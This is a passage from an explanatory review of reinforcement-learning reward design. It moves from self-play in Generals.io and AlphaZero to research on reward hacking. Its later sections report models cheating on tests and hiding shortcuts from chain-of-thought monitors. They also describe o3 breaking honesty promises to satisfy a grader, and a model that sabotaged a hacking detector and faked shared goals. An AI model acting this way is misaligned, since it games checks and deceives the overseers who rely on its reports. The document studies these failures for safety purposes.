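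Differences of a few points between the methods mean little. The experiments used different settings, and Self-Guide's own GRPO run on ALFWorld scored 83.6% instead of 77.6%. The GACA figures come from the best checkpoint of one trained model per task. ALFWorld is also nearly solved, so it is hard to tell the best methods apart.

On all these tasks, the models also had some success from the start. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model completed 14.8% of the ALFWorld chores and 7.8% of the WebShop purchases before any training. On a task where every attempt fails, HCAPO has no success to work back from, SCALE's critic learns to predict failure everywhere, and GACA has nothing to compare. TRACE and point matching could still give credit there, but only because someone has supplied the answer.

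## Self-play without shaping, and strategies nobody planned

In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself. A finished game normally has a winner and a loser, however badly both sides play, so the agent can learn from it without anyone supplying an answer or deciding what counts as progress. By contrast, a language model that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from it.

### One reward in 730 turns

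Generals.io is an online strategy game with several thousand active players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained on the two-player version with a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and no other reward. Its practice games averaged about 730 turns.

Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells, and wins by capturing the other player's general. Bases produce new units, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns adds one more. Players see only their own cells and the neighboring ones, plus a scoreboard with both sides' total land and army. Many good moves take a long time to bring a benefit. For example, taking a castle uses up 40 to 50 units, and the castle produces one unit every two turns, so it takes 80 to 100 turns to recover those units.

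One neural network with about 15 million parameters played both sides. It started with random weights and trained without any human games. Training took seven days on four graphics processors, and the settings in the paper imply about 40 billion turns of play. From April to June 2026, the finished agent played on the game's public ladder, where it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, 189–67 and 32–18.

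The reward alone was too sparse to get training started. The game places the generals at least 17 steps apart, and at that distance two untrained players hardly ever captured anything. Straka and colleagues therefore started the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The agent moved up a stage when it won at least 60% of its test games against an opponent that moved at random. This schedule is a form of human help, because a person had to notice that distance was the obstacle, but it contains no advice on how to play. People also chose some of the network's inputs, such as a record of where enemy armies last appeared.

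### What shaping had added

The previous agent, described in *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025), had more help. It first learned to copy moves from 16,320 games featuring strong players, then improved through self-play with potential-based shaping. The potential compared the two players' land, armies and castles, so the agent received a small reward whenever it pulled ahead. Training took 36 hours on one graphics processor.

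The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against an agent trained without shaping. The unshaped agent had settled on gathering an army and attacking, a strategy experienced players could fend off. The margin of error, about two percentage points, covers luck in the games but not in training, because the comparison used only one agent of each kind.

Straka and colleagues repeated the test with the newer method. They trained four agents on wins and losses alone and four with an added potential for land and army, each on one graphics processor. The shaped agents were slightly behind at the very beginning. After 24 hours they led by about 150 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games, and after 48 hours by about 90 points, or about 63% of games.

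Straka and colleagues hypothesize that the shaped agent's lead would keep shrinking with more training. The final agent trained on about 15 times as many turns as the agents in this test. The results fit the hypothesis, but four runs per reward can't establish it. After 48 hours, the leads in the four pairs of runs were +2, −1, +152 and +219. The average is 93, with a standard error of about 55, so the true lead could plausibly be zero or more than 200. The fall from 150 to 90 is about one standard error. The evidence for a lead on the first day is better, since the shaped agent led in all four pairs, although there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that if shaping made no difference.

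The older result also suggests that shaping may matter most when experience is scarce. At the old simulator's benchmark speed of about 3,500 turns per second, 36 hours of play would come to roughly 450 million turns, about 1% of the final agent's total. But the older agent also had a different network and different opponents, and it started from human games, so the difference between the two results can't be attributed to experience alone.

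The test also left out a generic improvement that the final agent used: training only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions. In a separate experiment, filters of this kind raised ratings by 150 to 250 points after 24 hours, at least as much as shaping did, and they required no knowledge of the game. Nobody has trained a shaped agent with both the filter and the full computing budget. The final agent became superhuman without shaping, but a shaped agent might have reached that level sooner or become stronger.

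### Why an equal opponent helps

If an agent succeeds once in a million tries, each attempt provides about 0.00002 bits of information on average. If it succeeds half the time, each attempt provides one bit, the maximum for a win-or-loss result.

Self-play keeps the agent near that point throughout training. When the agent learns a stronger attack, its opponent has the same attack, so the next thing worth learning is a defense. The difficulty therefore rises without a curriculum designer having to judge when the agent is ready for something harder.

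Self-play without shaping only works if games end with a result. When two untrained players in Generals.io wandered around without meeting, the program stopped the game after 2,048 turns and gave both zero. A language model that keeps failing has the same problem. Go doesn't have this problem because the rules can score any final board, so even random play produces a winner.

Another danger is that the agent learns to beat only its current self. The older unshaped agent probably attacked constantly for this reason. To counter this, Straka and Schmid used shaping and also had each new agent play its three most recent predecessors. The newer agent played only its current version, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. For the public games, Straka and colleagues used an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. Once training was under way,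 this average was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version, possibly because it could still handle opponents that the latest version no longer met.

### Carrying the result back to early moves

Frequent wins help with exploration, but credit assignment is still hard over 730 turns. To assign credit, the agent relies on a value function that predicts the final result from the current position.

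Suppose the prediction rises from 0.10 to 0.18 after a move. The move gets 0.08 of credit, plus 0.9 times the change on the next turn, 0.81 times the change after that, and so on. A change 50 turns later is multiplied by only about 0.005, so the final result has almost no direct effect on early moves. It affects them mainly through the predictions, which have to become accurate near the end of the game before they can be accurate earlier.

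With no discounting, a change in the prediction has exactly the form of a potential-based shaping reward. The agent therefore gets a signal on every turn, which it computes from its own wins and losses instead of from someone's opinion about the value of land and armies.

The network also learned things that the reward does not include. Straka and colleagues examined its 56 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input to combine. One head seemed to track the hidden enemy general. After the players had met but before the general was visible, this head focused most strongly on the correct 3 × 3 block of cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This does not prove that the agent relies on the head when it chooses moves.

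#### Adding search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), combined a value function with lookahead. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it like this:

1. Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations. It favors moves that the network considers likely, that led to good predicted results and that it has tried less often.
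2. It picks a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations went through each one.
3. When the game ends, the rules give a result of −1, 0 or 1.
4. The network adjusts its predicted result for each position toward the real one. It also adjusts its move probabilities toward the shares of simulations that each move received.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 50% each, but 600 of the 800 simulations go through the first because the positions after it look better. Training then moves the probabilities toward 75% and 25%, so the next search starts from a better guess. Once the network recognizes a position that is about to end in checkmate, a search from a few moves earlier can find that position. Training teaches the network to favor moves that lead there, and over many games it learns to do the same from positions closer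 to the opening.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on more than 5,000 specialized processors. It then lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program that used an evaluation formula refined by experts. The rules gave AlphaZero the following:

- the legal moves in each position and the position that follows each move, so that it could look ahead;
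- when a game is over and who has won;
- the layout of the board and special conditions such as whether castling is still possible;
- the typical number of legal moves, which set how much random exploration to add.

The programmers also matched the network's structure to the board's grid and ended very long games of chess and shogi as draws. They gave AlphaZero no piece values, opening moves or endgame tables.

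*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which needs even less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero because it learns its own model of how a game responds to moves. When it searches ahead, it isn't given the legal moves, the resulting positions or a signal that the game has ended. The game still supplies the legal moves for the current position and the final result. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go.

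The same method can be used for different games, but a network must train on each new game separately, over millions of practice games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well.

### Move 37 and the strategies a reward leaves open

In March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Professional commentators took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000. Lee won the fourth game with a move that had the same odds.

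Hassabis (2026) recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo first learned from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. If it had continued to be rewarded for matching experts, move 37 would have counted as an error. In self-play it was rewarded for winning, so an unusual move could become more likely if it led to wins.

The same reasoning applies to any task, and it explains how a reward can allow or prevent an out-of-the-box solution:

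1. A reward for the outcome alone ranks strategies by how often they succeed. Two strategies that succeed equally often are worth the same, whatever they look like.
2. A reward for prescribed steps adds an amount that depends on the route. The steps come from routes that somebody has thought of, so an unforeseen route usually skips some of them.
3. The unforeseen route now has to succeed more often just to make up for the rewards it misses.
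4. During training, the agent repeats whatever has earned rewards. It therefore spends more time on the prescribed route and is less likely to come across another one.

Suppose one strategy wins 60% of games and passes five checkpoints, while another that nobody foresaw wins 90% and passes only one. A win is worth 1, and each checkpoint is worth 0.1.

| Reward | Planned strategy | Unforeseen strategy |
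|---|---|---|
| Win only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Win, plus checkpoint rewards the agent keeps | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Win, plus checkpoint rewards it repays at the end | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The shaping in the second row changes which strategy is best, but the potential-based shaping in the third row does not. The shortcutting rule for language models has a similar purpose, since it gives full credit for a correct answer however the model reached it.

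Even the safe form of shaping affects what the agent tries. In the Generals.io test, a 20% lead in army size was worth about 0.12 when the players held equal land. An agent that gave up this lead for a surprise attack lost that 0.12 immediately and got it back only when the game ended. A well-trained agent would take that into account, but a beginner would learn about the loss long before it learned that the 0.12 came back. If training stopped early, the agent might never have tried the attack enough to learn that it worked.

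The older Generals.io agents show that less shaping doesn't always mean more original play. The unshaped agent got stuck on one crude attack. The shaped agent learned to dodge and feint in ways that, according to Straka and Schmid, even the top players had not shown. Rewarding only wins keeps every winning strategy available, but the agent still has to find them, and a good potential can help it survive long enough to do so.

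A reward for winning also gives an agent no reason to play unusual strategies for their own sake. AlphaZero rediscovered all 12 of the most popular human chess openings and played them often during training.

### Tasks with no opponent

Most tasks have no opponent that improves along with the agent. A maze or an unsolved theorem stays equally hard throughout training. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, where it learned from the points, and the results show how much this matters. Its median score was about 20 times the human level, but it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, 0 on Pitfall! and 0.4 on Venture, where the human scores were 4,753, 6,464 and 1,188. MuZero's search compares imagined futures by their predicted rewards, so an agent that has never scored has no basis for choosing among them.

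Comparing an agent's attempts with each other, as GRPO does, partly replaces an opponent because the standard rises as the model improves. But it works only once some attempts succeed.

The other parts of the method carry over better. Hassabis calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements in a formal language, the most direct descendant of AlphaGo, because it combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search. A proof checker can do much of what the rules do in chess, since it checks which steps are valid and whether a proof is complete. But it can't make a theorem easier for a beginner. Unless the training problems already range from easy to hard, a person or a procedure has to create that range, as Straka and colleagues did when they moved the generals closer together.

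Some tasks have built-in degrees of success. Hassabis also describes AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for more efficient algorithms and found a new way to multiply matrices. A slightly faster program is slightly better, so the agent can measure partial progress without anyone designing milestones. Proving a conjecture is harder in this respect, because a partial proof may have no value.

Hassabis argues that move 37 was only a glimpse of creativity, and that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go. Self-play can find unplanned ways to reach an objective that people have chosen, but it is not designed to invent such a game.

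### The mathematical proofs of 2026

AI systems also produced unplanned solutions in mathematics, where they had no opponent. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought a slightly adjusted square grid was close to the best arrangement.

The model found a better one using tools from algebraic number theory, which the mathematicians involved had considered far-fetched for this problem, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. Other researchers might have tried larger and larger pieces of one number system, which only leads back to Erdős's result, but the model kept the scale fixed and moved to richer number systems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that a person would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, work on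 the assumption that Erdős was wrong, think of translating the grid into number systems and know a specialized theory well.

In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of papers, as described in Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

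Other AI proofs followed an approach that people had already worked out. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's proof that the theory is mathematically consistent builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicist Edward Witten said that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

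OpenAI has published little about how it trained these models. It says the model behind the Erdős result was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching proof strategies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that the company credited its 2025 olympiad model's performance to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per problem, but withheld the technical details. OpenAI does not appear to have described the training behind the Unique Games proof, so it is unclear whether the models earned rewards only for correct final answers or also for steps, matching reference solutions or a judge's opinion.

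The computing time spent on each problem doesn't settle the question either. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, on thezvi, reports OpenAI's August statement that finding solutions to the ten problems with an early version of Astra would have cost about $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices. At that price, much of the ability must come from training, which OpenAI has not explained. The post also includes a remark by OpenAI's Noam Brown that the model had failed on other major problems. The successes also come from many attempts. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* says that hundreds of the October papers were a by-product of testing an unreleased model on 4,000 unsolved problems.

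The proofs are good evidence that AI systems can reach solutions nobody planned, including some that experts had thought unlikely. But the public record doesn't show what guided the models to the proofs, so they aren't evidence for or against automatic reward shaping.

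## Training signals that taught models to cheat or to hide it

OpenAI has not described the rewards used to train the models that produced its proofs. But developers and researchers have published details of training that went wrong, including what was rewarded and what the models learned from it.

### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, timing each pass to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

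The soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball had a reward for scoring goals, but the boat's only reward was the points it earned along the way, with nothing for finishing. Potential-based shaping could not have helped, because it preserves the best behavior under the task's own reward, and here that reward was the faulty score.

People had created this reward: the game's designers placed the targets, and the researchers chose to train on the score. One remedy OpenAI considered was more automatic. A program would train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function, which might favor finishing the race because most racing games do. But OpenAI warned that this inference could also go wrong. If leaving the road carried only a small penalty in all the training games, the agent might also treat it as unimportant where the stakes were higher.

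### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). It compares two reward functions, such as the true reward and the one used in training. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average returns of a policy π under each of them, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ for which

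J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from one policy to the other looks like an improvement under one reward and makes things worse under the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a separate reward for each room:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Training reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
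| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: attic and bedroom beat the kitchen |

Leaving the kitchen out of the training reward does no harm in the first row because each policy either always cleans a room or never does. If the robot can act at random, the pair of rewards becomes hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The training reward gives them 1 and 0.5, while the true reward gives them 1 and 1.5, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

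Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. When the agent can choose any random policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. For policies that can depend on the whole history, the proof is short:

1. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
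2. An agent can play the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise from their minimum to their maximum.
3. Any other policy therefore has the same return as one of these mixtures under the first reward, say at λ = 0.4, and the same return as another under the second reward, say at λ = 0.6.
4. The mixture at λ = 0.5 is then better than that policy under the first reward and worse under the second, which makes the pair hackable. The two values of λ must therefore always be equal, and so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

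Potential-based shaping passes this test because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. An automatic method that adds any other kind of reward will almost always create a hackable pair, even if the rewards look sensible.

The definition is very strict, though, because it compares any two policies, including ones that training would never produce. A hackable reward may therefore do no harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose not to consider only the best policy under each reward, since learning agents often end up with a different one, as did the grid-world agents that pressed a reset button and then failed to solve the task. They also describe a typical pattern in which the true reward rises at first and then collapses while the training reward keeps climbing, as happened with the robots trained directly on a language model's progress score.

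### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to this reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, including Argon. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

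Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, meaning it didn't mention them. If shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them in the solutions, the model would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by how often the model wrote about hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though the number of shortcuts had grown by about a quarter.

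In a comparable Google run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept writing about hacks at roughly the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

#### Why the model stopped mentioning shortcuts

Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time and a shortcut passes 90% of the time. A pass earns 1, and a detected shortcut costs 1. The checker recognizes 20% of shortcuts from the solution alone, but it recognizes all of them if it can read reasoning that mentions them. The average rewards are:

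| Behavior | Checker reads only the solution | Checker also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the checker used in training can read the model's reasoning, shortcuts that the model reveals there earn the least reward, but hidden ones still earn the most. If it can't, the model still has a reason to cheat but no reason to hide it, so a separate monitor can catch the cheating and the developers can fix the task.

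This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Some attempts use a shortcut and, by chance, don't mention it, as was the case for 11.2% of the shortcuts at the start of Google's run. Those attempts get more reward, so training makes them more common.

People chose to penalize shortcuts in this run, so the penalty did not come from an automatic shaping method, but the same thing can happen whoever designs the penalty. Any score based on the model's reasoning can rise because the model behaves better or because it writes something different, and changing the text is often easier. Penalties teach the model to leave things out. Credit for steps, as in point matching, could instead teach it to add results it never derived. A signal based on events outside the text, such as the number of tests passed or the position of a robot's arm, puts much less pressure on the model to change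 its written reasoning.

#### Attempts to keep the reasoning readable

Google's run repeated an earlier finding from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Researchers used a second language model to read the reasoning of models that were learning to code. The models often wrote openly about cheating, with thoughts such as "Let's hack". When the researchers penalized such thoughts, most of the misbehavior continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning of its most capable models.

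Google has a similar rule against training directly on its monitors' outputs or otherwise training against the monitors, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. An automatic shaping method that used a monitor of the model's reasoning to score each step would break this rule. A developer would have to either give up what may be the most convenient source of step-by-step feedback or accept that the reasoning will become less reliable as evidence.

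Another option is to teach models, before reinforcement learning begins, to admit what influenced them. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge hints in its prompt, for example that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. They then rewarded it for reaching wrong answers by following a kind of hint it had not seen in the first stage.

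| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Mentioned the hint's influence after it | Undetected hacks, share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 88% |
| Training to resist the hints | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit the hints' influence | 94% | 6% |

The prepared model could still cheat, but it almost always disclosed the cheating. The researchers had built the faulty reward on purpose, and it did not score the reasoning. The method might work less well with an automatic process reward that penalizes admissions, because training would then discourage the disclosure the method relies on.

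### Learning what the grader wants

A model that does whatever its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

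The method changes those beliefs and checks whether the behavior follows:

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In them, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code written in a certain style, for example with compact list expressions instead of loops.
2. It writes a second set in which someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style.
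3. The researchers train one copy of the model on both sets. They train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies then do coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the compact style.

The measure is

(rate when the grader wants the style and the leadership doesn't) − (rate when the leadership wants it and the grader doesn't)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

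The method needs two authorities in conflict. In early trials with only one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required the compact style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership would want to follow EU law. A model with the goal of helping users might likewise guess that users like whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues checked the final method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

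#### o3 early and late in training

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The model's preferences between other authorities changed little.

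The most worrying test involved honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised to be honest with a supervisor, and could only complete its task by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often without any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing. This suggests it was already acting as if finishing was what counted, and that its honesty depended on being told otherwise. Højmark and colleagues found that it often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning.

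Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. After another group trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to do this, its average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, even though the measured preferences were unrelated to cheating.

Automated graders gave the rewards in this kind of training, but people built the tasks and decided what the graders should check. The study did not test intermediate rewards. These might speed up the drift, because an agent scored at every step would have many more chances to learn how its scoring works, but no one has measured this. The results also apply only to coding-style tasks, and o3 is an older model.

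Developers usually correct a model's wrong goal by adding training examples in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behavior. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work for reward-seeking. A model that predicts its grader correctly earns full reward on the new examples too, so training doesn't penalize its reward-seeking.

### How unrewarded habits spread

Training can make a habit more common even if no reward mentions it. Biologists have a formula for the corresponding effect in evolution, the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to models trained with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. Written for this kind of training, the equation is roughly

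change in how common the habit is ∝ covariance(habit, reward) / spread of the rewards

The covariance is positive if attempts with the habit get higher rewards on average than attempts without it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and five succeed. Four of the successful attempts speculate about the tests, and only one of the failed attempts does. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.5, gives 0.3, so the habit becomes more common. If the habit had been equally common in successes and failures, the result would be zero.

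The researchers first tested this in a toy setting with a quality that earned reward and a trait that did not. The trait spread when it tended to occur with the rewarded quality and declined when it tended to occur without it, closely following the equation. A trait that never appeared in any attempt could not spread, even if it would have correlated with reward.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same idea to forecast how reinforcement learning will change a model. The forecasts start from how common each behavior is at the end of the previous stage, in which the model learns from example answers. That alone was informative, but some behaviors became much more or less common afterwards, and adding each behavior's advantage under the reward function made the forecasts more accurate. If the habit in the formula is earning reward itself, the covariance divided by the spread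 is just the spread, so the average reward should rise quickly while attempts differ a lot and level off as they become alike. Across 318 training runs, gains predicted this way had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

The formula also shows why reward shaping can have side effects. When every attempt fails under a sparse reward, training favors no habit, good or bad. An intermediate reward ranks some failed attempts above others, so training also favors every habit that happens to accompany a high score, including writing in a way the judge likes. This is true whether a person or a program produced the score.

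#### Why variety may favor reward-seeking

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whichever patterns in the model led to rewarded actions. One possible pattern is a motivation to seek reward, which favors any action the model expects to earn a high score. Some patterns help in only one kind of task, but this one can apply in every task that has a score.

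Suppose training can run for 20 rounds, and each round doubles the strength of the patterns that helped. A trick that works in one kind of task starts at a strength of 1 in 100, and reward-seeking starts at 1 in a million.

| Kinds of task | Rounds per kind | Strength of the trick for each kind | Strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 10,500 | about 1 |
| 3 | 6.7 | about 1 | about 1 |
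| 10 | 2 | 0.04 | about 1 |

With one kind of task, the trick ends up much stronger than reward-seeking. With ten, each trick gets two rounds of practice while reward-seeking gets all 20, so reward-seeking ends up about 26 times as strong as any one trick. This simple calculation assumes that reward-seeking helps equally in every task and carries over perfectly between tasks, neither of which is guaranteed in real training.

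*Physics of RL*, an online post, presents a more careful toy model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if training is varied enough. The boundary between where it wins and where it loses is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

This hypothesis matters a lot for the proposal to shape rewards automatically for any objective. A general model trained this way would see a huge variety of tasks, but the same procedure would generate the intermediate rewards for all of them. That procedure would probably have the same weaknesses on every task, so learning to predict it would help the model earn more reward on all of them. Handwritten rewards have different flaws on each task, so a trick learned on one is often useless on the next.

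Potential-based rewards would remove part of this incentive, since an agent can't increase its total by collecting more of them, but the agent would still have an incentive to work out how the final result is checked. The hypothesis still needs testing in large models. Højmark and colleagues observed reward-seeking rise during one run but did not compare runs with more and less varied tasks.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehavior

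A model that learns to exploit its reward may also start to misbehave in situations that have nothing to do with the reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with coding tasks from the company's real production training:

1. They started with a model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tests. One was to end the program early with the exit code that signals success.
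2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.
3. Throughout training, they tested it for unrelated misbehavior, such as sabotage and lying about its goals.

The model learned to cheat, and its scores on the other tests got worse at about the same point in training. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its reasoning in about half of the responses showed that it was only pretending to share its developers' aims. Nobody had trained it to sabotage or to pretend. Ordinary safety training on chat questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

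Three countermeasures worked:

- preventing the cheating in the first place;
- using more varied safety training, including agent tasks;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which is called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

The last result suggests that the harm came mainly from the model learning to do something it already regarded as forbidden, and less from the cheating itself. A soccer robot has no concept of forbidden behavior, so this danger applies to language models but not to agents trained from scratch.

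People wrote the automatic tests in these tasks, and the researchers deliberately supplied the tricks. If an automatic shaping method produced rewards with loopholes, the model might find them by itself. Developers would then struggle to prevent the cheating, because they would first have to discover each loophole. Inoculation prompting doesn't require a list of loopholes, so it may suit automatic rewards better. But it leaves the cheating in place, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behavior.

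A newer Anthropic experiment found narrower effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find, many badly designed or impossible to solve honestly. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated constantly on tests. On questions unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment.

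The two studies may differ because MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training, while Hacker Opus started as a version of Claude. Even if cheating stays within graded situations, an agent that earns a score for every step could still cheat often, since almost everything it does during training is graded. It might also treat any real task with a visible progress measure as graded.

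Cheating rates vary widely between developers. At the end of 2026, the security company Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios where they could pass a check without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports far higher rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent with 50 opportunities a day would still cheat about once every two and a half days.

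## What a working method would mean for safety

The proposal for automatic reward shaping came out of a LessWrong discussion about whether developers could make AI safer by relying less on reinforcement learning. The two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about how much the need for guidance would limit what an AI system might do.

### A robot and a distant mountain

The forum user porby compared two ways to train a two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometers to the east. In the first, the robot earns a reward only if it completes the climb. In the second, it earns a dense reward at every moment, and even a slightly misplaced toe reduces its reward.

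The dense reward makes training much easier, but it leaves the robot few ways to move. The sparse reward allows any behavior that gets the robot up the mountain. porby argued that if training with the sparse reward somehow succeeded, nobody should expect the result to look like walking. The robot might exploit a flaw in the physics simulator and launch itself across the world.

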